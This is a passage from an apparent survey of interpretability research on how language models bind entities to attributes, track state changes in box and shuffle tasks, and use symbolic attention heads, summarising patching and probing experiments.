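Most of these experiments used between two and seven pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that order alone no longer explains the answers. They distinguish three mechanisms:

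- Positional retrieval finds the answer by the place of its pair in the list.
- Lexical retrieval looks for the pair that contains the word in the question.
- Reflexive retrieval follows a pointer to the answer word itself, which an earlier step has already found.

All three normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which they differ. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenters then copy the vector at the last position from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer:

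| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann's pair | ale |
| Reflexive | the word *pie* | pie |

If the patch had no effect, the model would still answer *tea*.

With 20 groups of three items each, positional retrieval dominated in Gemma 2 2B when the patch pointed to the start or end of the list. When the patch pointed to the middle, positional retrieval accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were items near the position the patch pointed to, suggesting that the positional signal was imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms gave more precise signals in the middle of the list. The same pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

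Word order determines which of the two sharper mechanisms helps more. Suppose the text contains *Tim loves tea* and the question is who loves tea. The model has to find *Tim*, but it computed the vector at *Tim* before it reached *tea*, so that vector contains nothing about tea for a lexical search to match. The model can only use position or a pointer. In the experiments, reflexive retrieval mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and lexical retrieval mattered most when it came last. In the box text, the answer comes first, because *peach* comes before *Box 1*.

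The experiment above would give the same result whether the vector held a pointer to *pie* or the word *pie*. To distinguish these possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, *cod*, did not appear in the first. When they copied the vector from the second text into the first just before retrieval, the model did not answer *cod*, which suggests that the vector held a pointer that had no target in the first text. Copying the vector one layer later produced *cod*, because by then the vector contained the word.

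To combine the mechanisms, they gave each item i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to items p, l and r, respectively. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p, so the positional signal also favours p's neighbours. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour a single item. The weights w and the width σ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour after many patches.

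On patches not used for fitting, the predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that always chose item p scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating all items as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with an exact position lowered the score to 0.85.

Longer texts blur the positional signal further. With 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the groups, the signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The lexical mechanism weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

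### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced retrieval from beginning to end in Llama-3-70B. They used short stories with two characters, two containers and two drinks. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

In the recurring pattern, called a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to the payload, which is the content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model has to answer. An attention head there forms its query from the pointer, finds the matching key, and copies the payload. In the box text, the pointer and address would both be the marker "second", and the payload would be *peach*.

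This resembles an induction head, but an induction head needs only one copy because it finds its target by matching the current word to an earlier occurrence of the same word. In a lookback, *the* and *peach* are different words, so the model has to place a matching marker at both.

In the story, the model uses two lookbacks in a row:

1. By layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the characters and containers show whether each came first or second.
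2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at *coffee* contains the order markers of Carla and the cup, together with its own.
3. The markers of the character and container in the question reach the last position by layer 34. The first lookback matches them with those at *coffee* and retrieves the drink's marker, "second".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the second lookback uses this marker to find *coffee* again and retrieves the word.

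The clearest evidence concerns the last two steps. Prakash and colleagues took the vector at the last position from another story, where the answer was *tea*, the first drink. When they inserted it after layer 56, the model answered *tea*. When they inserted it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered *beer*, the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both questions. In those layers, the vector evidently contained the marker "first" but not yet a word.

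If the story states that one character can see what the other does, a further lookback seems to add what the observed character knows. The researchers located this lookback but could not determine exactly what it retrieves. They tested each step on 80 stories that the model answered correctly. Each story has only two drinks, which a positional marker is enough to tell apart, so these tests could not reveal the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in longer lists.

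Oh and Demberg (2026) provide independent support in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. They used texts in which two boxes exchange their contents, but one of their tests bears on pointers more generally. In Gemma 2 9B, they copied only the attention weights of one group of heads from another text, which changed where the heads read from without transferring any words. The logit of the object at the new location rose by 6.79. In a control where the other text had a different object at the same location, that object's logit rose by only 0.26. Models seem to vary in how they encode the pointer, since the binding signal appeared in both queries and keys in Gemma models but mainly in keys in Llama models.

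### What depends on the words, and what on their order?

The markers are largely independent of the particular words they bind. A marker from a text about shapes can bind people to countries, and "second" means the same for a peach as for a coat. Lexical retrieval depends on the word in the question in the way that looking up a variable in a computer program depends on its name, with the same procedure for every name. The multiple-choice task is a real exception, because the model stores the identity of the letter with the option.

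Separability has the strongest support. Feng and Steinhardt changed the pairs without changing the words. They also replaced a country's vector with one from another text, and the new country took over the old one's partner. These experiments are also good evidence of causal use. The causal evidence is less complete for the heads that carry out retrieval, because there are backup heads and the role of Group D is uncertain.

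The models also pass the test of binding, since the pair can be recovered, but the marker contains less information than a sentence does. A shared marker "second" links the peach to Box 1 without specifying that the peach is *in* the box. Markers transfer between tasks about homes, foods and colours, which suggests that they do not encode the relation. The model must represent the relation in some other way, and the effect of *not* in the experiments on Llama-7B shows that the retrieval circuit is sensitive to it.

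As with induction heads, the evidence on new fillers is limited because nearly all the names, objects and boxes in the texts are familiar single-token words, even though they are combined at random. When the attributes were whole biographies, replacing the first token's vector did not transfer the biography, because the information was spread over many tokens.

The mechanism differs most from a textbook symbol system in how it handles order. A program that stores the peach under index 1 retrieves it equally well from a list of two entries or twenty, but the models have trouble telling neighbouring entries apart in the middle of a long list. The markers also vary continuously. Feng and Steinhardt found that mixtures of binding vectors, which no text had produced, still worked as markers if they were far enough apart. When two markers were too close together, the model's accuracy fell to about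 50%, the level expected from guessing between the two pairs.

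## What happens when an entity's state changes?

In most of the binding experiments, the peach is in Box 1 and stays there. In recipes, stories and computer programs, things move, get used up or get replaced, so keeping track of them takes more than storing pairs. A model could update a stored record after every event, as a program would, or it could keep the original pairs and work out the current state only when a question requires it.

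### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the task that most of this research uses. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, with up to three objects in each, and then lists up to 12 operations. *Put* adds an object to a box, *remove* takes one out, and *move* transfers one to another box. The model then has to complete a sentence such as *Box 1 contains*. A symbolic program would solve the task with a table, shown here for three of the boxes:

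| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the initial description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| *Put the watch into Box 1* | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| *Remove the jar from Box 2* | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| *Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1* | – | peach, watch, apple | clock |

Each row depends only on the row above it and the current instruction, so the program can discard the text as it goes and still answer a question about any box at any point.

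Kim and Schuster built the box task because an earlier result was weak. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas reported that a probe could read the states of about 75% of entities from a model's vectors, in texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of those cases were trivial, because the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as *drain the fourth beaker* alone. On the remaining cases, the probe was right 3.1% of the time. Kim and Schuster therefore included no operation that empties a box, and they report scores by how many operations affected the box.

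When operations changed what was in a box, GPT-3 mostly repeated the box's initial contents. A GPT-3.5 model trained on a large amount of code did better. After seven operations on a box, it still listed the contents exactly in more than 25% of cases. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supports the link between training on code and entity tracking. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports the ability in much smaller models, so size matters less than these early results suggested.

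Kim and Schuster also trained T5, a smaller model, on the task. It became nearly perfect, and its accuracy dropped only slightly when the test used object names that were absent from this training. This is better evidence on new fillers than most binding studies offer, but it doesn't show how the model reaches its answers.

### Does the model keep a table?

Tang and colleagues looked for such a table, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last word of the question (*the* in *Box 1 contains the*). They trained one set of probes to predict which of the seven boxes, if any, held each object, and another to predict only whether each object was in the box that the question named.

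For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for the whole state stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the probes for the queried box reached about 0.9 (chance is 0.5). A third set of probes accurately identified which objects the text had mentioned. The vector thus contains information about many objects, but does not group them by box, except for the queried box.

The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the second set of probes performed, because most objects in the text are not in the queried box and a probe that usually predicts "no" will score well. These probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they identified were correct. At the box number in the question, just before the last words, the figures were 36% and 9%, so most of the information arrives only at the very end.

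The model might still store the table at other positions in the text, so Tang and colleagues probed each operation for the updated contents of the box it names. They found little there either (29% and 13% on the same two measures). These probes would miss a table that the model encodes nonlinearly or spreads over many positions.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question is given. If it instead applied the relevant operations one after another then, a layer at a time, as the tree-search model does when it moves up the tree from the goal, a box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Probes for earlier states were less accurate than those for the final state, but their accuracy peaked in roughly the same layers, which is what one would expect if they only benefit from the overlap between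 successive states.

CodeLlama-13B is an awkward basis for this conclusion because it is bad at the task. Without examples in the prompt, it listed the exact contents 5% of the time after one operation and 1% after seven, partly because it rarely outputs that a box is empty. But the layer experiment used only texts that the model answered correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 91% after one operation and 57% after seven, though the probing experiments used prompts without examples.

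Gathering everything at the end is a reasonable strategy for this task because every operation names the object it affects, so the last instruction that mentions an object determines its location. To work out that the apple is in Box 1, a model needs only the final *move* instruction that mentions the apple. It can look up all the objects in parallel, without simulating the steps in between.

### Putting objects in

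For *put*, Tang and colleagues found a circuit much like the one that binds objects to boxes in a static description. The two circuits share many of the heads that retrieve the answer. The heads that first link an object to its box mostly differ, but they function similarly, since the researchers could patch one circuit's heads into the other with little loss.

Both circuits also mark an object's place in the text in the same way. As in the experiments on static descriptions, patching the middle layers at the last word transferred an object's place in the text but not its name. The researchers then patched only the part of the vector that carries the place of objects in the initial description. This transferred the place of *put* objects equally well, and the reverse also held. The model therefore uses the same format to pair an object with a box, whichever kind of sentence established the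 pair, as one would expect from a symbolic description.

### Taking objects out

*Remove* is much less like an operation on a table. Tang and colleagues found that the model attaches a tag to the object rather than deleting the pair of object and box. The tag makes the object a less likely answer, whichever box the question is about.

Adding a *remove* instruction to a text raised the logits of most objects mentioned in it, but raised those of the removed objects much less, so their logits fell relative to the others. This also happened when the instruction concerned a different box from the one in the question.

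Probes could then read the status "removed" both at the object's name and at the box number in the instruction. To find out which position the model relies on, the researchers erased this information from one at a time. Erasing it at the object's name in early layers made the model include the removed object in its answer again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model thus encodes which box an object has left, but its answer depends on a "removed" tag at the object's name that does not specify the box.

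Take the text *The peach is in Box 0, the apple and the peach are in Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 0. Box 1 contains the*. A program would delete the peach from the entry for Box 0, leave Box 1 alone and answer *apple* and *peach*. The model reaches a different answer:

1. At *peach* in the instruction, it adds the tag "removed".
2. At the last word, it gathers the objects that belong to Box 1, the apple and the peach.
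3. The tag pushes *peach* down relative to *apple*, so the model answers only *apple*.

The original task cannot reveal this error, because no object occurs in two boxes. Removing the peach everywhere always gives the right result if there is only one peach. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which a global tag should cause mistakes. In the table, a failure means that the model wrongly left out the object, and a repair means that erasing the tag brought it back:

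| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repairs, CodeLlama-13B | Repairs, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| An object is removed and then put into another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The second situation is the fairest test, because in the first a reader might also wonder whether the writer had named the wrong box. The repair rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the single layer that worked best, and the 50% in the last row is based on about three texts. Repairs were rarer in CodeLlama when the object had been put back, probably because the model also has to track that *put* came after *remove*, and erasing a tag does not add that information.

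Finding new errors that a mechanism predicted is strong evidence for the mechanism, stronger than the probes alone. The errors also show where a symbolic description fails. The tag records that a peach was removed but doesn't bind the removal to a box, so the mechanism fails the binding test that the model passes for *put*. The larger model is less prone to these errors and handles returning objects almost perfectly, so it must have an additional way of keeping track. Tang and colleagues found signs of box-specific suppression but could not identify a circuit for removal.

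*Move* seems to combine the two operations, with a "removed" tag on the object and a new link to the box it goes into.

### Swapping contents without naming them

A swap is harder than these operations because the instruction does not have to name any objects. In Oh and Demberg's texts, Boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, and then someone swaps the contents of R and S. To predict what R now contains, the model has to combine the swap with the original description.

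The experiments on Gemma 2 9B suggest that the model accounts for the swap when it answers the question, instead of rewriting both pairs as soon as it processes the swap. Oh and Demberg call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding. The rabbit keeps its marker, "first", and the sock keeps "second". When the question is about Box R, the model changes the marker it uses for the lookup from "first" to "second", and then retrieves the sock from its place in the original description.

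Patching the vector at the end of the swap sentence mainly changed the answer for the box named in the original question. It should have changed the answers for all three boxes if the model had built the new state right after the swap. Patching the last position before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect. Another experiment altered the marker in the queries of the heads that determine where the model reads. The heads' main target then switched to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change of the same size. When the experimenters also altered the matching keys, the rate fell to 12%, as expected if the heads compare markers.

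A circuit with 38 of the model's 672 attention heads chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Similar circuits worked in three other Gemma and Llama models.

This finding fits Tang and colleagues' account, in which the model leaves the original pairs in place and resolves the change when it has to answer. The rebinding step looks more like a rule over variables than the removal tag does, because it redirects a pointer regardless of which object the pointer leads to. But a single swap needs only one redirection. Although some of the follow-up texts contained a second swap as a distraction, no experiment tested a long chain in which each swap acts on the result of the last.

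### Shuffling three items

Long chains are the subject of Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some of them already pretrained on ordinary text, to follow sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five items. Here is a short sequence with three:

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C |
| 1. Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C |
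| 2. Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A |
| 3. Swap positions 1 and 2 | C B A |
| 4. Rotate the last item to the front | A C B |

Working through the table row by row takes four steps. Li and colleagues found no model that did this. Some models learned what they call the associative algorithm, which first combines neighbouring moves and then combines the results:

1. One layer merges moves 1 and 2 into a single move, "put the first item last", and moves 3 and 4 into "swap the first and last items".
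2. The next layer merges these two into "swap the last two items".
3. Applied to A B C, this gives A C B.

Each further layer can double the number of consecutive moves that the model has combined. Seven layers can cover 128 moves, so the 12 layers of Pythia-160M are enough for 100. The vectors in the intermediate layers represent the overall effect of a series of moves, not the order of the items at some moment.

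Other models learned what Li and colleagues call the parity-associative algorithm, a variant that first rules out half the possible orders. A rearrangement is odd or even depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. The three swaps above are odd, and the rotation, which amounts to two swaps, is even. Three odd moves make the total odd, which leaves only three of the six possible orders: B A C, A C B and C B A. In early layers, a few heads attend almost exclusively to the odd moves, whose count determines the parity. Later layers determine which of the three remaining orders is right, again by combining ever longer stretches of moves.

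The evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, the researchers changed the first move of a sequence, then restored the original activations from the beginning up to some position, in one layer at a time. In the early layers, restoring a short stretch brought back the original answer. The stretch needed grew exponentially with depth, because the effect of the first move had already travelled further along the sequence. In the second, the number of positions for which probes could read the correct order also grew exponentially from layer to layer. A row-by-row procedure would produce steady growth instead. Li and colleagues caution that a model using the algorithm must show these patterns, but that a model could also show them for other reasons.

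The order of the training examples alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm and those trained from scratch towards the variant with the parity shortcut, while GPT-2 models were split about evenly. The researchers could also steer models towards the parity shortcut by first training them to predict only whether the result was odd or even.

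Both algorithms follow the structure of the task closely, and combining moves before applying them is a valid symbolic procedure. But three items allow only six rearrangements, so a layer could memorise the results of combining all 36 ordered pairs of rearrangements. Accuracy also fell steeply on sequences much longer than those in training, whereas a program would keep working. In models with the parity shortcut, the parity of the answer stayed correct at longer lengths than the answer itself did.

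### Why the two sets of results differ

Tang and colleagues found no layer-by-layer build-up of states, while Li and colleagues found a form of it. The wording of the task cannot explain this difference, because the models Li and colleagues trained still showed the associative patterns when the moves were written in English and the task asked only for the final order.

The two studies still differ in their training and their tasks. Li and colleagues trained their models on the task itself, whereas Tang and colleagues studied existing models without further training. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in each operation removes the need to track intermediate states. In the shuffle, which letters *swap positions 1 and 2* moves depends on the earlier moves, so no single instruction determines where A ends up.

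*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) puts this distinction into a general scheme. It sorts updates into four levels of difficulty, with examples from programming:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 |
| Replace it with another given value | x = 2 |
| Change it relative to its current value | x = x + 5 |
| Set it to the value of another variable | x = y |

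If each object's location is a variable, the operations in the box task belong to the second level, because *move the apple to Box 1* states the new value. Shuffles of three items belong to the third level, since two running counts are enough to determine the order, and shuffles of five belong to the fourth. Kim and Schuster's results fit this ranking. The trained T5 made almost all its mistakes on an instruction to move the contents of one box to another without naming the objects.

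Nobody has yet separated the effect of the task from the effect of the training. Doing so would require testing the same pretrained models on long chains of unnamed swaps, with and without special training.

### How many updates fit into a fixed number of layers?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect transformers to avoid step-by-step updates. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. If each new state depends on the previous one, it has to be stored at least one layer higher, and the model eventually runs out of layers. Lower layers at later words also can't use a state that was computed in a higher layer.

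Combining moves in pairs lets a transformer handle more updates before it runs out of layers, because the number of layers it needs then grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024), cited by Mozer and colleagues, proves that one entity-tracking task with n changes requires log n + 1 layers.

No fixed number of layers would then be enough for sequences of every length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) states this result for state tracking in general, assuming that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Roughly, the assumption is that some problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length cannot be solved at any fixed depth. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. The limit applies to shuffles of five items, which are among the hardest problems in NC¹. It does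 not apply to shuffles of three, which a transformer of fixed depth could in principle follow for any length. Li and colleagues looked for this fixed-depth solution too, and found that their models used only its first part, the parity count.

This limit also appears in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that current Gemini, Claude and GPT models do well on the first two of its four levels, but their accuracy on the other two falls as sequences get longer, to almost zero on the hardest problems.

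A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, so the model can use its full depth again for the next step. In the shuffle, a model that writes *B A C* after the first move needs to apply only one more move to get *B C A*. The register tokens of the tree-search model also hold intermediate results, but only within a single pass through the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on shuffles, especially in models with few layers.

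*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that chain-of-thought steps add little power if their number grows only logarithmically with input length, but considerable power if it grows in proportion to input length. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) notes that proportional growth is enough for all regular languages, which cover every system with a finite number of states, including boxes and shuffles.

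Mozer and colleagues consider writing things down a poor solution for inferences that people make without deliberation, such as settling on one meaning of *bank* and keeping it. They argue for architectures that carry a state forward from word to word. For the box task, Tang and colleagues suggest that writing down an updated list of contents has another benefit. The model's link between a removal and its box fades as more operations follow, and the list shortens the stretch of text over which that link has to last.

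## Are there attention heads that work on abstract variables?

The markers that bind an object to a box mostly reflect the order in which things appear in a text. A symbolic system should also be able to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to other words. Researchers test this with patterns such as ABA and ABB, in which A and B stand for any two words.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models prompts with two complete examples and the beginning of a third:

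| Part of the prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest |
| To be completed | ks ixe … |

The examples follow the rule ABA, so the next token should be *ks*. Under ABB it would be *ixe*. The tokens are random, and no two examples in a prompt share any, so knowing particular words doesn't help. An ordinary induction head cannot solve the task either, because *ks* and *ixe* do not appear in the earlier examples, which leaves no continuation to copy. Llama-3.1 70B answered correctly 95% of the time.

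### Three stages on one prompt

Yang and colleagues propose that the model answers in three stages, each with its own type of attention head:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work out the role of the last word in each example. At the second *iac*, such a head finds the first *iac* because the two tokens match. It copies the place of that word in the example ("first") without the word itself. This marks the second *iac* as an A. In an ABB example, the head would find the second word and mark the third as a B.
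2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the next variable. At the last position of the prompt, they attend to the third word of each example, where they find A both times, and write A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the variable back into a word. Their query at the last position contains A, which matches *ks*, and they copy *ks* to the output.

The variable therefore works as a pointer, much as "second" does when a model looks up what is in Box 1. Stage 3 requires a link between *ks* and A, and Yang and colleagues assume that something like a binding ID provides it.

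They tested the three stages by patching activations from a second prompt into the one above:

| Heads under test | Second prompt | Its own answer | Where they patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks | the third word of both examples |
| Symbolic induction | the same | ks | the last position |
| Retrieval | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks | ixe | the last position |

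In all three cases, a successful patch should move the model from its original answer, *ks*, towards *ixe*. In the first two rows, *ks* is the right answer to both prompts but is an A in one and a B in the other. Patching a head that carries words would therefore change nothing, while patching one that carries variables would replace A with B and make the model favour *ixe*. In the last row, the variable is A in both prompts and only the word differs.

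The score for each head is the change in the difference between two logits:

score = [L\*(ixe) − L\*(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

L is a logit in the original run and L\* is the same logit after the patch. In Llama-3.1 70B, the heads that carry variables were in early layers at the third words and in middle layers at the last position, and those that carry words were in later layers, as predicted. The strongest single heads scored roughly 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 for the three types. A score of 1 means that the patch multiplies the ratio of *ixe*'s probability to *ks*'s by about 2.7, so each head contributes only part of the effect.

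The attention patterns also matched the hypothesis. For example, at the last position, the retrieval heads attended to the first word of the incomplete example under ABA and to the second under ABB.

### Variables or words?

Patching shows that these heads affect the answer. To find out what they represent, Yang and colleagues compared each head's vectors across many prompts. If a head represents variables, its vectors should be similar whenever the variable is the same. If it represents words, they should be similar whenever the word is the same. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each prediction:

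| | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values: same variable | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Values: same word | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Outputs: same variable | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Outputs: same word | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The first two types of head mainly represent variables, and retrieval heads mainly represent words. The retrieval heads' queries matched the prediction for variables (0.57) better than the one for words (0.06), as expected if these heads use a variable to look up a word. The symbol abstraction heads' keys also matched the prediction for variables better (0.62 against 0.22), which fits the account less well because these heads are supposed to find matching words.

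The outputs of the abstraction heads also retain some information about the words. This need not interfere with the mechanism if part of the vector encodes only the variable. To check, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish A from B and tested it on prompts made from entirely different tokens. It was 98.6% accurate for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, which is strong evidence that both represent the variable independently of the words.

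Symbolic induction heads carry abstract content, but they rely largely on position to find the third word of each example. An ordinary induction head would search for whatever came before. With longer rules such as AABA and ABCB, the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads instead reflected a word's place within its example (0.63 and 0.73) more than the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29).

Finally, Yang and colleagues removed heads one type at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. For each of the three types, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect. They conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient, but by "sufficient" they mean that patching moves the output in the predicted direction. This is a weaker test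 than the one Prakash and colleagues used for the box task, in which they ran the model with all other heads fixed.

### Other tasks and other models

In Llama-3.1 70B, symbolic induction heads are different from ordinary induction heads. A head's score on the usual test for induction heads barely correlates with its score as a symbolic induction head (0.11). Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might also complete abstract patterns, so the two kinds could have been the same.

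Symbolic induction heads overlap much more with the heads that produce function vectors (0.86). A function vector is a summary of a task, such as "give the opposite", that a model extracts from examples. Yang and colleagues interpret the overlap as evidence that function vectors can implement symbolic computation. The overlap also fits a less symbolic reading, in which the heads encode "this is the ABA task" rather than "the next variable is A". Because there are only two rules, both readings predict the same results for most of these experiments.

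Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples. The stages were detectable and functional even when the models made many mistakes. With no examples in the prompt, the rule can't be inferred, and accuracy was 1%. Patching in activations from a run with more examples raised this to 56%, and raised one-example accuracy from 17% to 88%. Injecting function vectors also raised accuracy without examples, to as much as 86%, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. A version of the study titled *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* adds that patches at the induction stage still worked when the two prompts shared no tokens. The models seem to use the examples to identify which rule to apply, with the mechanism for applying it already in place.

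Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. The nine from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had all three types of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, yet they had heads that passed the tests for the other two types. So a model can have heads that pass the test for symbolic induction heads without having the whole three-stage mechanism.

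The three stages also appeared in the same order when Llama-3.1 70B solved two kinds of analogy. In one, the model is given the change from *i j k* to *i j l* and has to change *w x y* to *w x z*. It seems to retrieve *y* first, then convert it to *z* in later MLPs. In the other, it has to supply synonyms or antonyms, as in *lazy : idle*.

But different analogies sometimes involved different heads. Symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. Llama-3.1 70B seems to carry out one general strategy with several partly separate sets of heads, whereas a symbolic program would use a single procedure for any relation.

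### Training small models on the patterns

These heads developed during training, whereas people designed the symbolic programs for transformers in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. Training small models only on abstract patterns can help researchers find out what makes such heads develop.

*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) was an early attempt to find such heads. It used sequences such as 12312312 and 45645645, which share the pattern ABCABCAB. Most of the models with two or three layers learned to complete patterns that were absent from training, while models with one layer failed. The successful models had a head that attended from one sequence to the corresponding next digit of an earlier one. The paper calls this an abstraction head, but its evidence consists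 of attention patterns. Since every sequence has eight digits, a head that always attends a fixed distance back would produce much the same patterns.

Li and Webb intervened on their models. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 small on prompts with one example and a query, such as *iac ilege iac ks ixe*, to be completed with *ks*. Three heads in one layer behaved like the symbol abstraction heads of the large models. To measure how far the answer depends on an abstract role, the researchers averaged the vectors at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words. They then changed the vector z at the third word of a new ABA prompt, in every layer at once:

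z_new = z − average(ABA) + average(ABB)

All the words stay the same. If the model represents the role in a form that does not depend on the words, it should now answer *ixe*. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model gives the opposite rule's answer. The experiments that exchanged binding vectors used the same logic.

### More varied data, higher flip rates

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways:

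| What they varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary, with two rules | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | two: 5% | ten: 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The first row is the least informative. Models trained on so few examples memorised them and could not solve new ones, so their low flip rate is not evidence of a different way of solving the task.

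In the last row, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B. If *iac* is always an A, a model can recognise the rule ABA from the third word alone, without comparing it with the first. All the models did well on prompts like those they had trained on, however many words had fixed roles. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that *iac* was now a B, the models with a vocabulary of 100 failed if all words had fixed roles. Models with a large vocabulary succeeded even when all words had fixed roles, perhaps because learning to compare two words is easier than learning the roles of thousands.

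The figures don't isolate the effect of the number of rules, because the ten rules were also longer, with five-word patterns such as ABCBA.

The flip rates in the table describe models when they first reached 95% accuracy. When Li and Webb kept training the models with vocabularies of 50 and 100, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. These models had first solved the task with a statistical shortcut and switched to the abstract solution much later. With a vocabulary of 50, a much smaller network (two layers and about 0.5 million parameters) already had a flip rate of 96% when it learned the task, compared with 0% for the standard network. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the shortcut. Models therefore reach the abstract solution sooner with more diverse data, but they can also reach it with less diverse data if they are smaller or train for longer.

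### Is attention the source?

The small transformers inferred the rule as the large models do but applied it differently. The vector at the last position holds both words of the query, *ks* and *ixe*, in separate parts reserved for A and B. If the rule is ABA, the model rotates this vector over the following layers, which brings *ks* into the part that determines the output. If the rule is ABB, *ixe* is already in that part. Li and Webb found neither symbolic induction heads nor retrieval heads in these small models.

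Probes support this account. Li and Webb trained a probe on ABA prompts, where being an A and being the right answer coincide, and tested it on ABB prompts, where they do not. With 100% accuracy, the probe tracked the word's role in the first five layers and the right answer from the eighth layer onwards. The evidence for the rotation itself comes from the paths that the vectors follow through the layers, and Li and Webb did not test it with an intervention.

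Their second complication concerns the architecture. They removed features of the transformer that might favour symbolic processing, one at a time:

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate MLP weights for every position | 100% |
| The same matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
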